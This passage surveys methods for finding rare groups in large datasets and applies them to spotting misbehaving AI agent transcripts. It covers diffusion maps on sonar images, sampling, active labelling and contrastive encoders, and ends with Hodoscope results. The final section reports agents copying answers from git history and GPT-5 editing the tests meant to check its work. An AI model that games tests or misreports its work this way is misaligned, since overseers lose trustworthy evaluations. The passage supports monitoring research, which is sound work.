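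## Controlled tests on images, cells and standard datasets

Researchers can measure whether a method recovers a rare group only if they already know which items belong to it. Few agent logs include that information, so much of the evidence comes from other fields.

### Sea mines in sonar images

Mishne and Cohen tested their method on 28 sonar images of the seabed without giving it any examples of mines. Each image had 200 × 200 pixels and contained one sea mine. They expected a mine to measure about 15 by 3 pixels, or 0.11% of the image. The 20 transcripts make up about twice that share of a log of 10,000. A mine also casts a sonar shadow, which is usually larger than its bright spot, and in some images only the shadow is visible.

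Each item is a pixel, described by the small square of pixels around it. With a single sample, the procedure is:

1. Sample some of the pixels and link each one to the 16 sampled pixels whose surroundings are most similar.
2. Compute a diffusion map of the sample.
3. Extend the map to all other pixels with a Laplacian pyramid.
4. Score each pixel by how few pixels in a window around it have similar coordinates on the map. Skip the innermost part of the window, because the pixels right next to a mine pixel usually belong to the mine too.

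A diffusion map is a spectral embedding based on a random walk of t steps. Pixel x gets the coordinates λ₁ᵗψ₁(x), λ₂ᵗψ₂(x) and so on, where ψₖ is an eigenvector of the matrix of step probabilities and λₖ is its eigenvalue. Two pixels are close if walks that start from them tend to end in the same places. The factor λₖᵗ can make a small group harder to find by shrinking the axis that separates it more than the axes that describe the background. In the earlier example of a long, thin cloud, the group had a Laplacian eigenvalue of 0.04, so its λ is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. After ten steps, the group's axis has shrunk to 66% of its original length, while the axis for the slowest background wave is still at 98%.

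One image showed a mine's shadow on a repeating seabed pattern, and only about one in five random samples of 15% of its pixels revealed the mine. If the mine had the expected size of 45 pixels, a sample would contain about seven of them on average and would miss them all less than once in a thousand draws. So the samples that didn't reveal the mine almost certainly contained part of it, but too little to affect the map. A 15% sample of the agent log would contain only three of the 20 transcripts.

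If each sample has a one-in-five chance of success, it takes 14 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Together, they contain more than twice as many pixels as the image.

### Searching from coarse to fine

Mishne and Cohen's solution is to look for suspicious areas in a small, blurred copy of the image first. They blur the image and halve its width and height, then do the same again, which gives copies of 100 × 100 and 50 × 50 pixels. The search starts with the smallest copy:

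1. Sample a large share of its pixels, compute the map, extend it and score every pixel.
2. Mark the 5% of pixels with the highest scores as suspicious.
3. In the next larger copy, put all pixels that correspond to suspicious ones into the sample, and fill the rest of the sample at random.
4. Repeat up to the full-size image, and decide only there what counts as a detection.

The last round uses 4,000 pixels, or 10% of the full image. The 5% from the middle copy is 500 pixels, and each corresponds to four full-size pixels, so 2,000 of the 4,000 come from suspicious areas. If the mine is in one of those areas, the sample includes all 45 of its pixels, instead of the four or five expected from a random draw. The mine then makes up about 1.1% of the sample, ten times its share of the image.

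False alarms in the early rounds do little harm, because the last round can still reject them. If an early round misses the mine, the random half of the next sample provides another chance to find it.

The table compares five other schemes with this one.

| Scheme | Pixels used for the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | 10%, at random | Fewer mines found than with 20% |
| Larger sample | 20%, at random | Slightly better than 10%, much worse than coarse-to-fine |
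| Shrunken image | 30% of the 100 × 100 copy | Better than both random samples, with fewer false alarms |
| Sub-images | All pixels, in 16 overlapping parts with one map each | Finds about as many mines as coarse-to-fine, but with more false alarms |
| Full graph | All pixels at once | Similar to coarse-to-fine overall, but misses two mines completely |

The 20% sample is the fairest comparison, because coarse-to-fine search uses the same number of pixels in total. It took only about 15% longer than the 10% sample.

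The comparison between the full graph and coarse-to-fine search depends on the minimum size of a detection. When Mishne and Cohen counted every connected area of at least 5 pixels, every cutoff on the full graph's scores produced false alarms. At one cutoff, the full graph found 12 of the 28 mines (43%) with three false alarms. With a minimum of 20 pixels, it did slightly better than coarse-to-fine search.

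The two missed mines are the most interesting result for agent logs. The full graph contained every pixel of both, so sampling can't explain why it missed them. Coarse-to-fine search found both, though its final map contained only a tenth of the pixels. One mine was very small and the other lay on a rapidly changing background, so the background probably took up the leading eigenvectors, as in Nadler and Galun's examples. If so, oversampling helped by changing the proportion of mine to background pixels, and a map of the complete log isn't necessarily the best one for finding a rare group.

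Two images are weak evidence for that conclusion. Mishne and Cohen also set the window for the scores using the expected size of a mine, and that information wouldn't be available for an unknown failure. In a follow-up, *Multiscale anomaly detection using diffusion maps and saliency score* (2014), they reported better detection on sonar images with a new score.

### Can the same search work on transcripts?

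Blurring works on images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Most mines are therefore still visible in a smaller copy, but one disappeared when Mishne and Cohen searched only a half-size copy. Transcripts have no fixed layout, so they can't be blurred in the same way. An analyst could average each transcript's embedding with those of its closest matches, but if the 20 rare transcripts already lie among ordinary ones, averaging would move them even closer to the ordinary ones.

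Because actions within a transcript have an order, a search could start with summaries of ten consecutive actions, then look at single actions wherever a block seems odd. This might catch an agent that spends 15 steps trying to get around a permission error, but it would probably miss a single `git log` call, which a summary of ten actions could easily leave out.

Reserving half of the next sample for suspicious items doesn't require a spatial layout. For a log, the residual would be a better way to choose those items than a score computed on the map, because the residual can flag a distant group even if the first sample contained none of its members. The top 5% of 10,000 transcripts is 500, which is enough to include the 20 and quite a few one-offs.

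### Small groups in complete graphs

An analyst can still find very small groups in a complete graph by using enough eigenvectors. Cheng and Mishne tested a score that sums the squared values of many eigenvectors at each item. Their data had 5,000 points in total, with ten clusters of 50 points each near a ring-shaped background. The first ten eigenvectors mostly described the ring, while some later ones, such as the 24th and 26th, were concentrated on the clusters. With the best number of eigenvectors, the F1 score for separating all ten clusters from the ring was above 98%. In one setup, about 30 to 45 eigenvectors worked well.

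Real images were less predictable. In one sonar image, the mine first appeared with 6 eigenvectors and separated cleanly with 13, but with 100, parts of the background also became visible. In another, the mine appeared with 5 eigenvectors, faded as more were added, and was clearly separate again with 100. An analyst who doesn't know what to look for should therefore try several numbers of eigenvectors and inspect whatever stands out with any of them.

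Cheng and Mishne also used a calcium-imaging recording of living neurons, with 512 × 512 pixels, 8,000 time points and 197 neurons labelled by people. Neurons cover at most about 10% of the image in recordings of this kind, so the average neuron here covers at most about 130 pixels, or 0.05% of the image. That is a quarter of the rare group's share of the agent log. More neurons became visible as the number of eigenvectors rose from 20 to 250. Agreement with the labels levelled off at 200 to 250 eigenvectors and then declined.

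The labels are probably incomplete, so some apparent false alarms may be real neurons. The test separated neurons from the background but not from each other. The same kind of separation on an agent log would produce a set of unusual transcripts that someone would still have to sort into groups.

The image has 262,144 pixels, close to the 300,000 actions in the example log. Comparing every pair would mean computing about 34 billion similarities, but the graph links each pixel to only 50 neighbours, which is about 13 million links. A team with 300,000 actions may therefore not need landmarks.

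Finding the neighbours then takes the most computation. Mishne and Cohen built their full graph with a fast search that returns close neighbours but not always the closest. This made computing the map about 18 times faster than with an exact search, and detection results were very similar. They warn that such searches get worse as the data's true number of dimensions grows, and that this number is often unknown in advance. For embeddings of 3,072 numbers, a team could check the fast search on a few hundred actions by comparing its results with the exact neighbours.

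### Benchmarks that can't show small clusters

Studies of the Nyström method usually measure overall results on standard datasets. Bouneffouf compared ways of choosing landmarks on nine datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), using 2% to 10% of each dataset as landmarks. The methods included the least-similar rule from the previous section and a new variant that picks more items than it needs, groups them with k-means and uses the centres as landmarks. A "tuned" version uses the eigenvalues of a small sample to decide whether to add the k-means step.

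The table gives the reported accuracy in percent for five of the datasets. All columns except the last combine several Nyström approximations.

| Dataset | Items | Classes | Random | k-means centres | Least similar | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 178 | 3 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 8 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| Shuttle | 14,500 | 7 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 44.3 |
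| a7a | 16,100 | 2 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 27.0 | 26.2 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 26 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 53.3 | 57.6 |

The tuned method had the highest average on six of the nine datasets. K-means centres did slightly worse than random sampling on Yeast and a7a, although Bouneffouf writes that every method beat random sampling.

The meaning of "accuracy" here is unclear. The a7a dataset has two classes, and matching two clusters to them in the better of the two possible ways always gets at least half of the items right. Yet every method scored below 28%. The scores probably aren't the share of items in the right cluster, though they may still be useful for comparing methods.

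They also give almost no information about rare groups, even though Shuttle contains some. In UCI's file of 14,500 Shuttle records, the four smallest classes have 39, 13, 4 and 2 members, a total of 58 records (0.4%). If a method put all 58 in the wrong clusters, a measure that counts every record equally would fall by at most 0.4 percentage points. The standard deviations for Shuttle are between 1.8 and 3.9 points, so a loss that small would be hard to distinguish from variation between runs. Reporting the share of each class that ends up in a cluster of its own would have shown, with the same data, how well the rare groups were separated.

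The k-means step could even make a rare group harder to find. If the first stage picks one of the group's 20 members and a few one-offs that lie in roughly the same direction, k-means may replace them with their average, a landmark that resembles none of them well.

### Small matrix errors can grow

Many studies of the Nyström method measure how close the approximate similarity matrix is to the true one. But spectral clustering first divides each similarity by the square roots of both items' total similarities. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2020), in *Scalable Spectral Clustering with Nyström Approximation*, warns that this step can greatly amplify the effect of a small error in the similarity matrix, because the totals are wrong too.

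The effect is large in the earlier worked example, where similarity is 1 within each kind of transcript and 0.01 between them. Before normalising, the approximation that had erased the rare group was accurate to within 0.2%.

A rare transcript's true total similarity is 20 × 1 + 9,980 × 0.01 = 119.8, while an ordinary one's is about 9,980. Dividing by these totals makes the similarity between two ordinary transcripts about 0.0001 and that between two rare ones 1/119.8, or about 0.008. The rare group's block is now a substantial part of the matrix, but the approximation still sets it almost to zero, so the error is about 16% by the same measure as before. Analysts who compare methods by matrix error should therefore measure it after normalising.

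The order of the steps also matters. Pourkamali-Anaraki criticises earlier methods for reducing the landmarks' similarity matrix to k directions, where k is the number of clusters, before normalising it. Suppose the ordinary transcripts form 30 separate groups of about 333, each with one internal direction of variation a tenth as strong as the group itself. In the raw similarity matrix, the eigenvalues are about 333 for each ordinary group, 33 for each internal direction and 20 for the rare group. The rare group ranks 61st, so keeping only 31 directions would lose it. After normalising, all 31 groups have eigenvalues near 1, and the internal directions have eigenvalues of about 0.1.

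A method that keeps the top 31 directions of the raw matrix loses the rare group, even if some of its members are landmarks, while a method that normalises first keeps it. Pourkamali-Anaraki's algorithm uses the landmarks' eigenvalues to choose how many directions to keep, combines these directions with the similarities to all other items, and only then computes the k leading eigenvectors of the normalised matrix. This should help small, well-separated groups, provided they have landmarks.

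### Sampling rare cell types

Cell biologists often look for a rare cell type among hundreds of thousands of cells, each described by the activity of its genes. Hie, Cho and colleagues (2019) introduced a sampling method called geometric sketching in *Geometric Sketching Compactly Summarizes the Single-Cell Transcriptomic Landscape*. The program groups cells with similar gene activity into boxes of equal size. It adjusts the box size until the number of occupied boxes roughly matches the desired sample size, then draws cells from randomly chosen boxes.

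These samples captured rare cell types better than uniform samples did. In umbilical cord blood, a sketch also led the researchers to a rare group of inflammatory immune cells, which they then confirmed in laboratory experiments. This is closer to finding unknown failures than a test with known labels is, because the researchers hadn't defined the group in advance.

The benefit may be smaller for near-identical failures. Cells of one type can differ in many genes, so even a rare type may fill several boxes. If the 20 transcripts all fit into one box, a sketch of 1,000 with one transcript per box contains exactly one of them. This represents the group more reliably than a uniform sample does, but the analyst would still have to look up that transcript's closest matches in the full log.

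Density-dependent downsampling handles this better. Qiu, Simonds and colleagues (2011) used it in *Extracting a cellular hierarchy from high-dimensional cytometry data with SPADE*, for data on proteins in single cells. For each cell, the program counts the cells within a fixed distance. With ρ for this count, the probability of keeping the cell is:

- 0 if ρ is at or below a floor, to remove noise
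- 1 if ρ is between the floor and a target
- target/ρ if ρ is above the target

The earlier log has 9,480 identical ordinary transcripts, 20 rare ones and 500 one-offs. If each count includes the transcript itself, the counts are 9,480, 20 and 1 respectively. With a floor of 5 and a target of 20, the rule removes all the one-offs and keeps all 20 rare transcripts and about 20 ordinary ones. About half of the sample is then rare, whereas nearly all the landmarks chosen by plain inverse-density sampling were one-offs.

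The floor works like the minimum number of neighbours in the previous section and poses the same risk to loose groups. If an analyst sets it to remove the sparsest 1% of a real log of 10,000 transcripts, it deletes 100 of them. Before deleting anything, the analyst could vary the distance and check whether the same transcripts always fall below the floor.

### Asking a person for labels

Another approach has a person label a few items during the search. Rare-category detection aims to show that person at least one example of every class with as few labels as possible. If the person reads transcripts in random order, the first of the 20 turns up after about 476 transcripts on average (10,001/21).

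Pelleg and Moore (2004), in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, made a useful distinction between anomalies that matter to the user and anomalies that are merely odd. Their method works in rounds:

1. Fit a mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds, using any labels so far.
2. For each cloud, find the items that belong to it but fit it worst.
3. Take items from the clouds in turn and ask the person to label them. The person can add a new class at any time.
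4. Fit the model again and repeat.

Taking turns keeps one widely spread cloud from supplying all the candidates. In tests, the method could quickly find a few tens of anomalies among hundreds of thousands of records, an even lower rate than 20 in 10,000.

Some of the labels still go to one-offs, and these don't help the model much because no other items resemble them. If the 20 items and the 500 one-offs all fit the model equally badly, the person labels about 25 items on average before reaching one of the 20. That is far fewer than 476, and one person could label 25 in an afternoon if the transcripts aren't too long.

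He and Carbonell (2007), in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, look for sudden changes in density instead. For a class with an expected 20 members, the method finds the smallest distance r at which any item has 20 neighbours. It then counts the neighbours n(i) of every item within r, and gives each item the score

s(i) = max (n(i) − n(j))

where j ranges over the items near i. The score is high if i lies in a dense spot and a nearby item doesn't. The person labels the item with the highest score, and if it isn't from the rare class, the method widens the area in which it compares counts and tries again. He and Carbonell found examples of every rare class with only a fraction of the labels that random sampling or Pelleg and Moore's method needed.

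This method can find a rare group inside the region of ordinary items, where residuals and methods based on poor fit tend to miss it. But it assumes that the density of ordinary items changes smoothly, and agent logs contain many near-duplicates. If an agent retries the same command 40 times, those 40 actions make the distance r tiny. Items in a slightly looser group of 20 then have almost no neighbours within r and get low scores. Removing duplicates first would help. The method also needs the expected size of the rare group, so an analyst looking for an unknown failure would have to try several sizes.

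Both papers took the labels from the datasets, so the simulated person always recognised the right class, but a real reader of agent transcripts may miss some cases. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the copied bug fix in Zhong and colleagues' example as routine until they explained the exploit, and a person could easily make the same mistake with a silent search failure. If the reader recognises only 10 of the 20 cases, the expected number of labels before the first recognised case rises from 476 to 909 with random reading, and from 25 to 47 if the reader sees only the 520 unusual transcripts. Showing each candidate with its closest matches may help, because one search with no results looks normal, but ten in a row for text that plainly exists look suspicious.

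## Experiments on neural encoders trained on unbalanced data

A neural network can learn the map instead of computing it with linear algebra. It may also lose small groups, because training usually reduces an average error, and 20 transcripts out of 10,000 contribute little to most averages. How much this matters depends on whether the network learns to reproduce spectral coordinates, to embed items by comparing them with each other, or, as a sparse autoencoder, to break a language model's internal activity into a dictionary of features.

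### Networks that reproduce a spectral map

Mishne, Shaham and colleagues (2015), in *Diffusion Nets*, train an encoder to turn an item into its diffusion-map coordinates, and a decoder to turn the coordinates back into the item. Apart from a small penalty on large network weights, the encoder minimises

(1/2m) Σᵢ ‖o(xᵢ) − Ψ(xᵢ)‖² + (η/2m) Σⱼ ‖(P − λⱼI)oⱼ‖²

Here m is the number of training items, o(xᵢ) is the network's output for item i, and Ψ(xᵢ) contains the item's true coordinates. P is the matrix of random-walk step probabilities, and oⱼ lists every item's output for coordinate j. The second term is zero if each oⱼ is an eigenvector of P, so it keeps an item's output consistent with its neighbours' outputs. On a noisy test curve, the error was about twice as high without this term. When η was too high, every output collapsed to zero, which also makes the term zero.

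The first term works surprisingly well for small groups. If the 20 transcripts have their own unit-length eigenvector, its value is about 0.22 for each member, while an eigenvector spread over the whole log has values of about 0.01. An encoder that ignored the 20 would therefore add about as much error as one that ignored a whole background axis. The encoder learns whatever coordinates it is given, so this helps only if the map includes the group's axis.

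The way Mishne and colleagues build the map also helps, because they divide each similarity by both items' total similarities before computing the random walk. This makes the map depend less on how densely the items are packed. In the earlier example, where the similarity is 1 within each kind of transcript and 0.01 between them, a random walk on the raw similarities has an 83% chance of leaving the group of 20 at each step. The division lowers that chance to about 6%.

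Mishne and colleagues train on all items at once. They warn that small random batches work poorly with the neighbour term, because an item's neighbours may not be in the batch. In a batch of 100 from 10,000 transcripts, a member of the rare group would share the batch with another member only about 17% of the time.

### Reconstruction error as an outlier test

Classical extension places a distant item by averaging landmark coordinates. An encoder doesn't follow this rule, so it could place an unsampled group almost anywhere on the map. In the journal version of *Diffusion nets*, Mishne, Shaham and colleagues (2017) define an outlier as an item whose extended coordinates differ from those it would have had if the map had included it. By this definition, all 20 members of an unsampled group can be outliers, even though they resemble each other.

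Checking the definition directly would mean recomputing the map, so they use the decoder instead:

1. Pass every training item through the encoder and then the decoder, and compute the average reconstruction error.
2. Do the same with a new item.
3. If its error exceeds a chosen multiple of the average, disregard its coordinates.

They tested this on two microscope images of patterned semiconductor wafers, each with one defect. For each image, they drew 2,500 random patches of 8 × 8 pixels, reduced each patch from 64 numbers to two coordinates, and reconstructed every patch in the image. The defects stood out in a plot of the reconstruction errors. Because the training patches were random, some may have included part of the defect. The test could still work because two coordinates were enough to describe only the regular pattern.

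Unlike the encoder's loss, the decoder's loss depends on group size. It averages the reconstruction error over all items, so reconstructing the 20 badly adds little to the loss, which is useful for an outlier test. But two wafer images without detection rates are weak evidence, and a repeating pattern is unusually easy to compress. Transcript embeddings vary in many more directions, so ordinary transcripts may also have large errors. As with the residual, a cutoff makes sense only relative to the errors on ordinary transcripts.

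The journal version also compares the encoder with classical extensions on points from a noisy curve. The largest encoder had a lower error than the Nyström method, geometric harmonics and an improved Laplacian pyramid at every noise level. However, the test left out one point at a time, so it doesn't measure the encoder's error when a whole group is missing.

### Contrastive training as spectral clustering

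Contrastive training makes altered versions of each item, such as two crops of the same photo. It then trains the network to place versions of the same item close together in embedding space and versions of different items far apart. For transcript summaries, the versions could be paraphrases.

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, show that this can amount to spectral clustering. Their loss for an encoder f is

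−2 E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²]

where x and x⁺ are versions of the same item, x and x⁻ are independent draws, and E is the average over such pairs. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Build a graph of all possible altered versions. The weight w(x, x′) is the probability that a random item produces that pair.
2. Normalise the weights as in spectral clustering, which gives the matrix A = I − L. Find the matrix F with k columns that minimises the sum of squared entries of A − FFᵀ. The best F contains the k leading eigenvectors, up to scaling and rotation.
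3. Write each row of F as √wₓ f(x), where wₓ is the total weight at x, and multiply out the square.
4. One of the resulting sums is constant. The others are weighted by the probabilities of drawing x and x′ as a matching pair and as an independent pair, so they are the two averages in the loss.

The network therefore learns a spectral embedding without anyone building the graph, which would be too large to store. *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* (2023) similarly links SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, to spectral clustering.

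If a group makes up a share p of the data, has no links to the rest and gets its own axis, its optimal embedding has length 1/√p. The group then contributes −2p × (1/p) + p² × (1/p²) = −1 to this loss, whatever its size. For the 20 transcripts, the embedding would be about 22 times as long as an ordinary one.

Many contrastive methods compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. If every embedding in the example had length 1, moving the 20 to their own axis would lower the loss by only 2p(1 − p), or 0.004, while separating two equal halves of the data would lower it by 0.5, or 125 times as much. These numbers are only a guide because the common methods use somewhat different losses, but fixing the length does seem to remove much of the protection for small groups.

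HaoChen and colleagues' theorem bounds the error of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples with the encoder frozen, provided the embedding has more than twice as many dimensions as the graph has clusters. The error is averaged over all items, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the probe can identify rare ones. Misclassifying all 20 rare items would add only 0.2 percentage points to the error.

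### Tests on long-tailed images

Researchers usually test contrastive training on long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. CIFAR-100-LT, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, typically has a ratio of 100, with 500 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. At that ratio it has roughly 11,000 images, so a class of 20 images makes up about the same share of the dataset as the rare group does of the agent log.

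*Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data* (Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) and *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2022) both report results for SimCLR trained on this dataset. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent for the most frequent third and the rarest third of the classes.

| How the embedding was tested | Frequent classes | Rare classes | Source |
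|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the nearest training image | 53.9 | 7.3 | Kukleva and colleagues |
| Majority of the ten nearest | 58.5 | 2.8 | Kukleva and colleagues |
| Probe trained on the long-tailed labels | 62.2 | 3.9 | Kukleva and colleagues |
| Probe with about 5 labels per class | 33.5 | 19.1 | Kukleva and colleagues |
| Probe with 100 labels per class | 48.7 | 44.0 | Zhou and colleagues |

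With enough labels, the rare classes do almost as well as the frequent ones, so the encoder keeps the information that distinguishes them. But for a new image from a rare class, the nearest training image belongs to another class about 93% of the time. An analyst looking for an unknown failure has no labels and depends on those neighbours, so the first two rows are the better guide to clustering. Those rows may understate how well clustering would group near-identical failures, because photos in one class can look very different. A class with five images also can't supply more than five of the ten nearest neighbours, however good the embedding is.

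SimCLR divides similarities in its loss by a temperature τ, which affects frequent and rare classes differently. A small τ mainly pushes each item away from its closest neighbours and spreads the embeddings out, while a large τ pushes whole groups apart and produces tight clusters, which can absorb rare items. Kukleva and colleagues found that frequent classes did better with a large τ and rare ones with a small τ, so they cycled τ between 0.1 and 1 during training. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 53.9% to 57.1% for the frequent classes, but only from 7.3% to 8.3% for the rare ones.

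In *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization*, Zhou and colleagues looked for rare images during training by keeping a running average of each image's loss. They assumed that the network learns rare images more slowly. After the early stage of training, the 10% of images with the highest averages were a reliable source of rare-class images. They then altered high-loss images more strongly to make the network learn more from them. Combined with an earlier method, this raised rare-class accuracy in the 100-label test from 45.9% to 49.5%. A team that trains an encoder on its own log could use the running losses to choose transcripts to read, though one-offs would probably have high losses too.

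Accuracy isn't always lower on rare classes. Zhou and colleagues trained plain SimCLR on Places-LT, a long-tailed collection of scenes, and measured 31.1% accuracy on frequent classes and 35.6% on rare ones. Some classes may be easier to recognise than others.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, offer an explanation of how rarity weakens learning. In their simplified network, a neuron's alignment with a feature scales with the feature's frequency relative to the most common one, and fewer neurons specialise in a single feature as frequencies become more unequal. Their theorem guarantees at least on the order of m × d^(−r²) specialised neurons per feature, for m neurons, d features and a frequency ratio of r. With 100 features and a ratio of 10, that is m × 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small to guarantee even one such neuron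 in any real network. Because this is only a lower bound, such neurons may still exist.

The proposed remedy is to switch off the neurons with the smallest weights in each training round. According to the theory, these neurons respond to rare features, so items with those features get a higher loss and influence the next update more. On the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, this raised overall accuracy from 74.2% to 81.3%, but the gap between frequent and rare classes hardly changed, from 5.7 to 5.6 points. On CIFAR-100-LT, the gap fell from 7.1 to 4.4 points.

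### Why rare classes can borrow features

*Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (Liu, HaoChen et al., 2021) compared supervised training, which uses labels, with self-supervised training, which includes contrastive methods. The balanced and unbalanced datasets had the same total number of images, so they differed only in balance. Imbalance reduced accuracy less for self-supervised training in every configuration. In one test on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, a self-supervised encoder reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 85.8% when trained on balanced data.

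To find out why, they built a dataset of five frequent classes with 5,000 images each and five rare ones with 10 each. The rare images made up 0.2% of the total, the same share as the 20 transcripts. In the frequent images, the left half determined the class and the right half came from a random picture. In the rare images, the left half was blank and the right half determined the class. A probe on the rare classes scored 70.1% with the self-supervised encoder and 44.3% with the supervised one. A supervised network trained on only the 50 rare images scored 36.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

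The self-supervised encoder learned useful features from the right halves of the frequent images, even though those features were unrelated to the label there. The same effect could help an encoder represent rare failures in agent logs. A silent search failure, for example, consists of familiar parts (a search, a pattern, an empty result) that an encoder can learn to represent from ordinary runs. The effect would help less with a failure that looks unlike anything else in the log. The probe also used 25,000 labelled images, and Liu and colleagues experimented mainly on images, leaving text to future work.

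### Rare in the log or rare in the training data

Nearly all of these imbalance ratios describe the encoder's training data. They apply directly to a team that trains or fine-tunes an encoder on its own log, where the failure makes up 0.2% of the training data. A pretrained embedder's output doesn't depend on the log, so what matters is whether its training text contained enough similar descriptions.

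Hoang, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset*, give some support for starting with outside data. They first train a network on unlabelled images from outside the long-tailed dataset, then use it to guide contrastive training on that dataset. Their method did better than earlier ones on four datasets. A team adapting an embedder to its log may therefore be safer using the pretrained version as a guide than training without one and letting the log's frequencies determine the embedding.

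The nearest-neighbour results are relevant to pretrained embedders because part of the problem arises after training. In any unbalanced collection, a member of a small group has few possible neighbours from its own group and many from other groups that could lie closer. Diffusion Nets learn a map of a particular log, so their results apply to the mapping step even when a pretrained model produces the embeddings.

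### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. Training minimizes the average reconstruction error, so a feature that is rarely needed reduces this error less than a common one.

Anthropic measured this effect in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training data. A concept was more likely than not to have one if its frequency was at least roughly one over the number of features in use (about 12 million in the largest dictionary). Even that dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although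 the model could name all of them.

If the same rule held for a dictionary trained on an agent log, the dictionary would need about 500 features in use to represent a failure that occurs in 20 of 10,000 transcripts, and about 15,000 for a failure that occurs in one of every 15,000 actions. These are rough extrapolations, since Anthropic counted occurrences in ordinary text. Training a dictionary on general text instead removes the dependence on how often a failure occurs in the log, and an analyst can then run any transcript through the model the dictionary was built for.

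*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses existing dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2 models to explore sets of prompts. Its program records how strongly each feature responds to each prompt, reduces these numbers to a few dimensions, and groups the prompts with a nearest-neighbour graph. It then tests which features are stronger in one labelled group than in the others. The graph recovered language groups more reliably than standard clustering methods, and the program found features for code, mathematics and harmful content.

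These tests didn't involve rare groups. The language test, for example, used 500 prompts per language. The statistical comparison could work on a small group. If one feature were stronger in all 20 transcripts than in any of the other 9,980, the p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁴, which would remain significant after correcting for tens of thousands of features. But the analyst would first have to know which 20 transcripts to compare with the rest. The grouping step could miss them, since it first reduces the data to its most variable directions. The dictionary may also lack the right feature. It probably has one for "search returned nothing", but the bug is that the search returned nothing for text that was there.

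## Tests on agent logs where the misbehaviour is known

None of the evidence so far tests a complete pipeline on agent logs with known misbehaviour. The evaluation of Hodoscope, a tool Zhong and colleagues built to look for unknown misbehaviour, comes closest. They ran it on three logs in which simple rules could identify many of the bad actions afterwards, so they could measure how many actions a person has to read before finding a bad one.

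Hodoscope searches for behaviour that is more common in one group of runs, such as the runs of one model, than in the others, not for behaviour that is rare in the log as a whole. The assumption is that misbehaviour is usually spread unevenly across groups, because one model has learned a trick the others haven't, or one benchmark has a loophole the others lack.

### How Hodoscope compares groups of runs

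The pipeline begins with the two-line summaries from the first section. Zhong and colleagues tuned the summary prompt on 19 ordinary actions, including the same operation in different projects, until similar actions got similar embeddings. None of the 19 involved cheating. The prompt also requires the summary of a failed action to mention the failure.

The next step is to make a t-SNE map of all the embeddings. The program first copies the actions of the smaller groups, with a little random noise, until all groups are the same size. Otherwise, a group with far more actions than the others would supply most of each action's neighbours. The program discards the copies once the map is finished.

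The program then estimates how densely each group fills each part of the map, by placing a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averaging the bumps. If f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, and there are K groups, the density difference is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (average of the other K − 1 groups' densities at p)

The map uses red to show areas with a positive difference. A reviewer picks a group, looks for red areas and clicks on a few points to read the actions behind them.

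For people who prefer a list, the tool also suggests a reading order. The first action is the one with the largest density difference. After that, each action i of the group has the score

score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × (distance from i to the nearest action already chosen)

and the highest score comes next. The weight w runs from 0.1 to 1 where the group is denser than the others, and from 0 to 0.1 where it is sparser. An action from a part of the map where all groups are equally dense therefore has to lie ten times as far from the earlier choices as one from the most distinctive part. The distance term, borrowed from farthest-point sampling, keeps the list from showing 20 near-copies in a row.

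### Three logs and a count of actions read

| Log | Target group | Comparison | Actions in target group | Misbehaving actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14 other models | 940 | 163 (17.3%) |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 | 4 other models | 4,006 | 132 (3.3%) |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks | GPT-5 on the original tasks | 26,375 | 297 (1.1%) |

In the first two logs, agents read a project's git history to find code they were supposed to write themselves. In the third, GPT-5 edited the tests meant to check its work.

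*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates impossible tasks by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. One version changes a single expected result, and the other adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The agent is told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so it must have cheated in any run that passes, and nobody has to judge its motives.

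Zhong and colleagues counted only edits to test files as hits, because a fixed rule can detect these reliably. GPT-5 also cheated in other ways, such as adding special cases for the tests, so someone reading the logs might notice something wrong before reaching the first hit.

The test was run ten times, each time on a random half of every group's actions. The table gives the average position of the first misbehaving action in the target group's reading order.

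| Method | Commit0 | SWE-bench (iQuest) | ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| With a weaker summariser and embedder | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 31 | 8 |
| Without the comparison between groups | 1 | 4 | 62 |
| Distance only | 11 | 40 | 149 |
| HDBSCAN, tuned with the true labels | 4 | 87 | 20 |
| Uniform sampling | 6 | 29 | 91 |

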